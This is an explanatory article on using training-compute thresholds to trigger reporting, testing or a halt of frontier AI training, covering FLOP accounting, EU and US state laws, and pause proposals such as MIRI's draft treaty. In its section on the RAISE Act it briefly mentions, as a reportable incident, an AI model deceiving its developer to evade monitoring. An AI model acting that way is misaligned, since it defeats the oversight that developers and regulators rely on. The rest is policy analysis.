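# Compute and Model-Size Thresholds as Triggers for Halting Frontier AI

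## What is an input threshold, and how is training compute counted?

An input threshold is a set amount of a resource used to build an artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as training arithmetic, chip cluster size, number of parameters, cost or power draw. A capability threshold is set by what tests show a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help. Lawmakers and treaty drafters who want an input threshold have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer takes on extra duties when a general-purpose model's training exceeds 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the world to halt work on superintelligence until it can be done safely, has drafted an example treaty that would forbid new training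 runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's figure. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives MIRI's reasons for its threshold.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Large AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculations joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), during training an algorithm adjusts the connections when the model makes mistakes, so that performance improves over very many examples without anyone writing the rules by hand.

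Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), by training it to predict each next token. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant. Developers then make it usable in post-training, partly through fine-tuning and partly through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earned a high score from human raters or an automatic check.

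Post-training used to take little compute compared with pretraining. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at about 1 percent of pretraining compute in the usual case and about 14 percent in the highest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. A study of the same name by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the EU's Joint Research Centre cited an estimate that post-training used roughly 20 percent of the whole compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

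Inference is the running of the finished model. When a user types a request, the model computes an answer token by token, without changing its parameters. A single request takes far less computation than training. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, cite 3 × 10^23 operations for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 3 × 10^11 for a single inference, a ratio of a trillion to one. Across hundreds of millions of users, though, inference can use more computation in total than training did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, which is one reason people dispute what a compute limit should count.

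### What a FLOP is

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored as digits with a movable point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled and chip speed to the car's speed. In an example from Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at full speed for a week. Because a limit on training compute applies to the total, a small cluster can exceed it given enough time, and a very large one can stay under it by stopping early.

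### Counting from the model: the 6ND rule

A developer can estimate total training compute from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. This rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and follows from the computation needed to train a network on one token.

In the forward pass, the network processes a token and outputs a prediction. Nearly all of the computation is matrix multiplication. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product is added to a running sum. This takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, per parameter, and 2N FLOP for a network with N parameters.

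In the backward pass the training algorithm works out how the error in that prediction depended on every parameter. It moves back through the layers, and at each layer it does two jobs, each about as large as the layer's share of the forward pass. One job is to compute how the layer's own parameters should change. The other is to compute how the error depended on the output of the layer before, so that the procedure can continue there. Each job costs about 2 FLOP per parameter, which adds 4N. Forward and backward together come to 6N per token, and D tokens therefore cost

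C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty but below the EU's threshold.

The same reasoning gives the compute needed to run the model. Inference needs only the forward pass, 2N per token, so running the model has used as much compute as training it after 3D tokens, or 30 trillion in the example.

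The rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many models are instead mixtures of experts, which contain multiple subnetworks and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters in N, so a model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active at a time, would need the same 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the same tokens. D includes repeated tokens. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission gives the example of a model whose developer passed 61 billion tokens through it 164 times, and counts this as about 10 trillion tokens.

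The rule also omits the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text. This part comes from attention, the mechanism that transformers, and so nearly all language models, use to relate each token to the others in the text. In the accounting of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of the omitted part of the forward pass to the part they count is the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network). This ratio is very small for wide models and short texts. Erben and colleagues checked the rule on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with some 5 percent of its training on texts of 131,000. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent below the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25.

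### Counting from the hardware

The chip-time method requires no knowledge of the model at all. It multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice (the utilisation) and the time:

C = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the uncertain figure in this calculation. Chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips, so a real run falls well short of the rated speed. *Estimation*, the method page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large runs. Erben and colleagues give a wider range, 20 to 60 percent.

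Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model trains it on 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation. The Commission assumes that each chip has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. After 88 days, or about 7.6 million seconds, the chips have executed 2,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.6 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the result of the 6ND rule. With 20,000 chips at the same utilisation, the run would take about nine days.

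Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster, and going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles their peak speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Estimates of training time can depend heavily on precision and utilisation. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which matches the chips running at their full 16-bit peak throughout. The same job would take five years at 40 percent utilisation, or two and a half with 8-bit numbers.

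Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* set out both ways of counting. According to Erben and colleagues, the two usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the figures. The Commission lets developers choose their method and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. That error is small compared with the tenfold gap between 10^24 and 10^25, but it matters when a developer plans to end a run just below a threshold. The uncertainty is much larger for models whose developers publish little. For its most speculative entries, including GPT-4, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence range of a factor of 31 in either direction.

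Practice differs on which operations to include in the total. The Commission wants a cumulative figure that includes post-training and the generation of private synthetic data, while Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining.

### Scaling laws and proxies

Compute interests regulators because of scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the resources used in training and a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models across a wide range of sizes and found that loss falls as a power law in compute, provided that model size and data grow with it. With the exponent they measured, about 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the losses of more than 400 models with the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where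 E is the loss that more scale cannot remove, A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters (N), and B/D^β is the loss added by training on too few tokens (D). The curves are regular enough for companies to predict a large model's loss from small trial runs, but they hold only for given algorithms and data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls a scaling law a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. MIRI points out that algorithms and data are both improving, so a given ability takes less compute over time.

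The same compute budget can train quite different models. Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same budget to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Their results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the best use of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would be a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, rather than the example's 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Developers often depart from the rule on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a small model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter costs less to run.

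Low loss is linked to danger only indirectly. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Training compute is therefore a proxy, measured because it correlates with a model's risk, which nobody can measure directly.

### Filter, test trigger and halt trigger

A line at, say, 10^25 FLOP leaves open what happens to a developer who crosses it.

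The threshold may work as a filter. Developers of models above it have to report the training run to the authorities and perhaps describe their security measures. The great majority of models fall below the threshold and are exempt. If a model above it is harmless, the developer just has some paperwork to do.

With a test trigger, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must evaluate it, for example for its usefulness in cyberattacks or weapons development. The threshold only determines which models are tested, and what happens next depends on the results. The EU's AI Act requires both reporting and testing above its threshold, and Pistillo and colleagues likewise recommend treating a compute threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. The word "filter" commonly covers both reporting and testing, since neither stops training.

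A halt trigger is a threshold at which training must stop, or which a planned run may not cross, regardless of any test results. MIRI's draft treaty contains both a filter and a halt trigger. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to declare it, obtain approval and accept monitoring. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be prohibited.

The uses also differ in when the figure must be known. A filter can still do some good if compute is counted only after training ends. A halt trigger must take effect before or during training, so it has to be based on a quantity that someone can calculate before the model exists. Training compute meets that condition because, as Hoffmann and colleagues observe, developers often know beforehand how many chips they will have and for how long.

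Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter. Their general principle is that the cruder a proxy is, the less burdensome and final the requirements attached to it should be. A ban on training is about as burdensome and final as a requirement can be, yet several proposals would trigger one at a compute threshold. This raises the question of whether a threshold suited to filtering can also justify a halt.

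## What do compute thresholds trigger today?

Current laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers must report, test and publish. No law in force in the European Union or the United States in December 2026 forbids training past a set number of operations. The table gives the EU's threshold and two American ones, the second of which takes effect in January.

| Law | Threshold | Operations counted | Duties above the threshold | Status, December 2026 |
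|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | All training, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The original run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Publish a report on each new model, report safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
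| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | As in California | As in California, with faster incident reports; large developers also register and pay a fee | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

### The European threshold

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", chiefly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to establish from outside, so Article 51 presumes that any model above the compute threshold has them. Heim and Koessler explain that the developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must do so before training ends if it knows that the model will cross the threshold. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

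The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported above it and thought there might be a handful more. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but two months later Bertuzzi found no commitment to a change. In July, EU legislators amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplifies how the Act applies. In a September survey of threshold rules, *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari still lists 10^25 as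 the figure in force and points out that it doesn't count compute used for inference.

When a threshold used as a filter is outdated, regulators and developers waste effort examining models that have become ordinary. If 10^25 had been a halt trigger, developers could not lawfully have trained those tens of models.

### The American states

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, its first bill with a compute threshold. The bill also used a cost threshold, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts the compute threshold in all three laws at 10^26. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's and adds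 a requirement for yearly audits by independent firms from 2028.

New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the threshold. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, which is above the threshold even though neither stage reaches it alone. The law also covers a developer that has only begun such a run and intends to use that much compute.

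Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those above the compute threshold with yearly revenue over $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they define dangerous levels of capability, how they test for them and which safeguards they apply in response. Crossing the compute threshold therefore requires a company to set its own capability thresholds. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million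 for each later one, and set up a unit in November to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

One clause in the New York law makes registration a condition of working on frontier models. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and its share of the state's costs paid. Illinois has the same rule, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. The New York statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details but not how dangerous the model is, and the clause gives officials no power to refuse it on that ground. Failing to file carries a penalty of $1,000 a day, so a company that trained for 90 days without filing would owe $90,000 in penalties, on top of the unpaid fee. That is small next to the computing cost of a 10^26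 run, which Heim and Koessler put at about $70 million.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends this emphasis on disclosure in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He thinks mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A fixed limit on training is a very prescriptive rule, so his defence of the state laws is, if anything, an argument against halting training at the same threshold.

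### Washington's change of measure

The first American compute threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about any model they had trained or planned to train with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above the general threshold. They knew of one model above the biological threshold, according to outside estimates. Pistillo and colleagues note that President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

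Trump's own order on frontier models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a capability threshold rather than a compute threshold. It has federal agencies design a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the final determination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Crossing this threshold does not halt development either. The framework for developers is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance permission to develop a model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

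Congress could still override the state thresholds. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft would also override them, but would let the federal government block models it considered unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Test schedules inside the companies

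AI companies have adopted voluntary policies that tied tests to multiples of effective compute rather than to a fixed total. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If a developer doubles its training compute and better algorithms make each operation twice as productive, effective compute rises fourfold.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months regardless of compute growth. The tests had to include fine-tuning, since a partly trained model may have abilities that appear only after further training. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published a few months later, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's Frontier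 Safety Framework of May 2024 called for them at every sixfold increase.

The spacing between tests was a compromise, because each round takes a lot of work but a long interval could let a model change a lot unnoticed. Under the fourfold rule, a model with three times the effective compute of the last one tested might not be due for a test until the three months were up. The rule also determined only when to test. Whether Anthropic could continue training depended on the test results and on whether its safeguards were good enough for a model with those abilities.

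Releases, internal use and fixed schedules now trigger much of the review that multiples of effective compute once triggered. Anthropic rewrote its policy in early 2026 around risk reports that it publishes every few months. The state laws use similar triggers. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer's framework must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in 2026 to match the three state laws, according to Crowell & Moring.

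### Why start with compute?

Heim and Koessler argue for compute largely because a regulator can know it early and cheaply, whereas a capability test has to wait until there is a model to test. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or its training data. Compute is also fairly hard to game, because cutting it while using the same algorithms makes a model weaker, whereas a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without weakening the model much.

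Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide when a fuller assessment is needed. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out a full ecological assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The initial threshold does not determine the remedy in any of these cases. Heim and Koessler want AI regulation to work the same way, with capability tests and risk assessments determining the safeguards. Models trained with equal compute can differ in ability, as Gopher and Chinchilla did. The harm they cause also depends on who wants to misuse them and how well society can defend itself, which a count of operations does not measure.

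They allow two exceptions. A compute threshold may trigger precautions, such as strong protection of the weights during a large run, if the developer can drop these precautions once tests show they are unnecessary. It may also trigger firmer duties if it is so high that only a few rich companies reach it.

A halt could be presented as a precaution of this kind, and a high enough trigger would affect only a few rich companies. But a halt has trouble meeting the condition on precautions. A developer that adds extra security still has a model to test, and may find that the security was excessive. If the training run is banned, there is no model to test, so any evidence for lifting the ban has to come from smaller models, better theory or general safety research.

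### The dispute after the California veto

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A month later, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that regulating by actual risks would hurt small companies most. Without a threshold, every developer would have to run slow, expensive dangerous-capability tests on every new model. Large companies could afford these tests but many startups could not, and nearly all the extra effort would go on models that nobody expected to be dangerous.

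The article suggested a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the compute expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above it, and regulators would raise the threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous. The article called it "foolish" to let compute alone decide whether a company may release a model.

The argument about startups holds as long as small developers stay below the threshold, but they will not stay below it indefinitely. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of a 10^26 run would fall tenfold in about seven years. Crowell & Moring report projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state laws already protect small developers in a second way, through a revenue test. In New York, a developer with a very large model and little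 revenue must report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but need not register or write a safety framework.

Newsom had also asked for an expert report. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools to implement policy". They advise lawmakers to state first what a policy is meant to achieve and then design the threshold to suit. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric, not just adjust its value, because the technology changes quickly. The policies they have in mind are disclosure, outside assessment and the reporting of harmful incidents. On their reasoning, the fact that 10^26 is a sensible threshold for requiring disclosure is little help in deciding whether training should stop there, or at the 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty.

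Some of the case for using compute thresholds as a filter also applies to a halt, since compute is just as easy to estimate and check. But much of the rest depends on the consequences being mild. If a halt stops a harmless model, the developer loses the model and the public loses its benefits. The wish to spare startups doesn't justify stopping large developers. Anyone who wants training to end at a compute threshold therefore has to show that waiting for test results would be too dangerous, and no current law is based on that assumption.

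## Who has proposed halting at a compute line, and where?

Proposals to halt AI training at a compute threshold date back to March 2023 and have put the threshold anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. All are meant to prevent AI that people cannot control. They differ on how close to the strongest existing models training should stop, and on whether people may keep using models already over the threshold.

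### The calls of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It proposed that labs and outside experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to one. More than 31,000 people have signed it.

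The letter gave no compute figure. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) responded to the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. It said that most researchers consider total training compute a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. The threshold still had no number, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's rough estimate of that compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

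Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *TIME* the same month that a six-month pause was far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt and so could not learn from it. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the cap as training algorithms became more efficient. He did not give a starting figure for the cap. To enforce it, states would track every graphics processor sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

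Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued mostly about the airstrikes. One commenter, who put the chance of catastrophe below 20 percent, called the plan "absolutely insane" because bombing Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is nearly certain without a halt, and on that assumption the risk of war looks much more acceptable.

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a treaty with two thresholds. Developers above 10^21 FLOP, the "Danger Threshold", would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. States would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold". The ban on possession and use makes the treaty much harsher than the open letter. By Epoch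 AI's estimate, GPT-4 took about twenty times the permitted compute, so a country that joined would have had to take it out of service.

Besides limiting compute, Miotti's treaty bans human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in most or all domains), however little compute they take. Member states would review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year, since dangerous systems are expected to need less compute over time. One weakness is that the treaty counts only 32-bit operations, whereas the usual figures for AI chips and GPT-4 refer to 16-bit ones. Read literally, it would let a developer train in 16-bit numbers without using any of the allowance.

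### Aguirre's two caps and the "Compute Pause Button"

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Anthony Aguirre (2023), a physicist who helps lead the Future of Life Institute, proposed indefinite limits on both the compute used to train a model and the speed at which it runs. He estimated that about 10^25 FLOP of training produces a model that matches typical people across many intellectual tasks. Such a model handles text at about human speed when run at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. He wanted the limits set near these levels. He argued for the speed limit because people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that works far faster than they do. Aguirre conceded that the real danger might begin one or two generations of models later, but he wanted to stop at once because a race between companies and countries gets harder to interrupt as the systems become more powerful.

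By 2025 he had settled on much higher caps of 10^27 FLOP for training, more than any existing model had used, and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model, about the full speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. These caps are a backstop against runaway superintelligence. For dangerous systems below them, he relies on strict legal liability and on safety rules based on how capable, general and autonomous a system is. A lower compute cap depends less on other rules but forbids more harmless training.

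Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. It combines limits built into chips, a registry that tracks chips from factory to user, and export and production controls to make training runs above the threshold physically difficult as well as illegal. They prefer compute to tests of dangerous capabilities as the trigger because such tests miss dangers nobody has thought to look for. They also considered memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, but found these too complex and variable for a clear signal to stop.

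Al Ramiah and colleagues are less definite about where the line should go. They mention an initial ceiling of 10^25 FLOP and a cluster capacity limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, but they present these as figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing them triggers "higher scrutiny" rather than a halt. They explain in detail how to stop a run at a given number, but leave the choice of number to an expert panel, which would use broad capability tests to keep it up to date.

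### What the MIRI agreement would do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the MIRI draft treaty with the 10^24 limit. It contains the full treaty text and a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps all four of the draft's main thresholds.

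| Threshold | What it applies to | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Declaration, advance approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Prohibited |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Any cluster of AI chips | Registration and a place in a monitored facility |

The draft would require a developer training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they would check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities during training, but only in this range. Above 10^24 FLOP, good test results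 would not get a run approved, although the technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues close the gap in Miotti's definition by counting operations either in the format the developer uses or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher. A developer therefore can't lower the total by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

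An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would exceed the limit. Countries would have 120 days to find all clusters over the limit and submit a register of them. A big data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned, but the owners of smaller clusters on the register might have to move their chips into a monitored facility and use them remotely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, and only this one requires countries to consolidate their chips this way.

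People could keep using existing models, including those over the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have openly released weights, so nobody could recall every copy. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant to stop developers from turning these models into much stronger ones.

DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in all. If post-training accounted for roughly 20 percent of that, as in the estimate cited by Erben and colleagues, it took 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the draft's limit. Under the agreement, a company could keep running DeepSeek-R1 but could not repeat the post-training that turned the underlying model into a reasoning model. Light fine-tuning for a particular use would usually remain legal.

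### Why 10^24?

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they chose to limit compute instead. They had to set the limit without knowing how much compute a dangerous system needs.

MIRI openly calls its choice of thresholds a gamble. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but nobody can reliably tell from the loss whether a model could, for example, do AI research unaided, and algorithms and data keep changing. MIRI is betting that the methods known when the agreement begins are not good enough to produce superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP. It is also betting that 10^22 FLOP, below which developers need no approval, will still be too little even if someone secretly discovers better methods after the agreement has restricted such research.

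MIRI put its limit well below the frontier, at a scale of training that costs about a million dollars, largely because it was unsure how close AI was to becoming dangerous. It compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead, and concludes that the driver should brake hard. In late 2025, MIRI did not consider the leading models dangerous in the relevant sense, but thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to admit that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there were anecdotal reports of AI speeding up AI development inside the companies.

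The delay before any treaty takes effect is another reason for a low limit. MIRI expected a delay of one to two years and used an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP training run at the start of the agreement would match what took between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025. That range includes DeepSeek-R1, at 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. So although the limit is only a quarter to a fifth of the compute used for these models, it might allow new models about as good by the time it applied. Faster progress would make the limit much looser. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the top rate, after one year's delay, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 6 × 10^25, three times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's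 training compute.

A higher threshold would be easier to enforce, since a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but MIRI gave this little weight. It also decided against aiming simply to freeze AI at its current level, which someone worried mainly about job losses might want. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, and it would accept models somewhat better than today's if anyone could say how much better is safe.

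The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, has a more practical basis, since hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident and models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless.

### Sixteen chips for two years

Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to fit the training limits. People may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without registering them, so the question is how much training such a cluster could do in secret. The calculation assumes 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation. At that precision an H100 has a peak of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them would execute

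16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

Dividing 10^24 by this speed gives about 63 million seconds, or 730 days. Scher and colleagues call these settings realistic but optimistic. Buying faster chips wouldn't help, because each would count as more than one H100-equivalent.

An unregistered cluster at the size limit would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI thinks someone might well detect a run that long. But the same cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, so its owner could quickly finish a run that the agreement requires them to declare, without declaring it. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think training at that scale probably poses minimal risk. The cluster limit is therefore much better at preventing violations of the ban at 10^24 FLOP than at preventing evasion of the monitoring that begins at 10^22.

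The protection also depends on finding the larger clusters. At the same settings, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a site of that size.

### Is the line too low or too high?

The obvious objection is that the limit lies below models already in wide use. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both exceed it, though neither was at the very top of the field when Scher and colleagues wrote. MIRI itself says that too low a threshold would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". The limit would also burden companies unevenly, because a company with a strong model from before the agreement could keep selling access to it, while a newcomer could not use the same compute to build a rival.

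Scher and colleagues point to arms treaties that set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. This precedent shows that states will sometimes accept such a limit, but it is less useful for choosing a compute threshold. A warship's tonnage is closely tied to its fighting power, whereas the capability of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP rises as algorithms and data improve.

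The limit is also far below the thresholds in EU and Californian law, so it is hard to win support for it from governments that don't yet regard such models as advanced. But those laws use their thresholds only to determine who must report and test.

A stronger argument for a higher limit is that if dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP have not led to catastrophe, that much compute is evidently survivable with the methods of 2025. This supports MIRI's bet, but it equally suggests that a limit of, say, 10^25 would have been safe with the same methods. The case for the lower limit depends on better methods arriving before the agreement starts, or despite its restrictions on research, so someone who expects those restrictions to work well has less reason to insist on 10^24.

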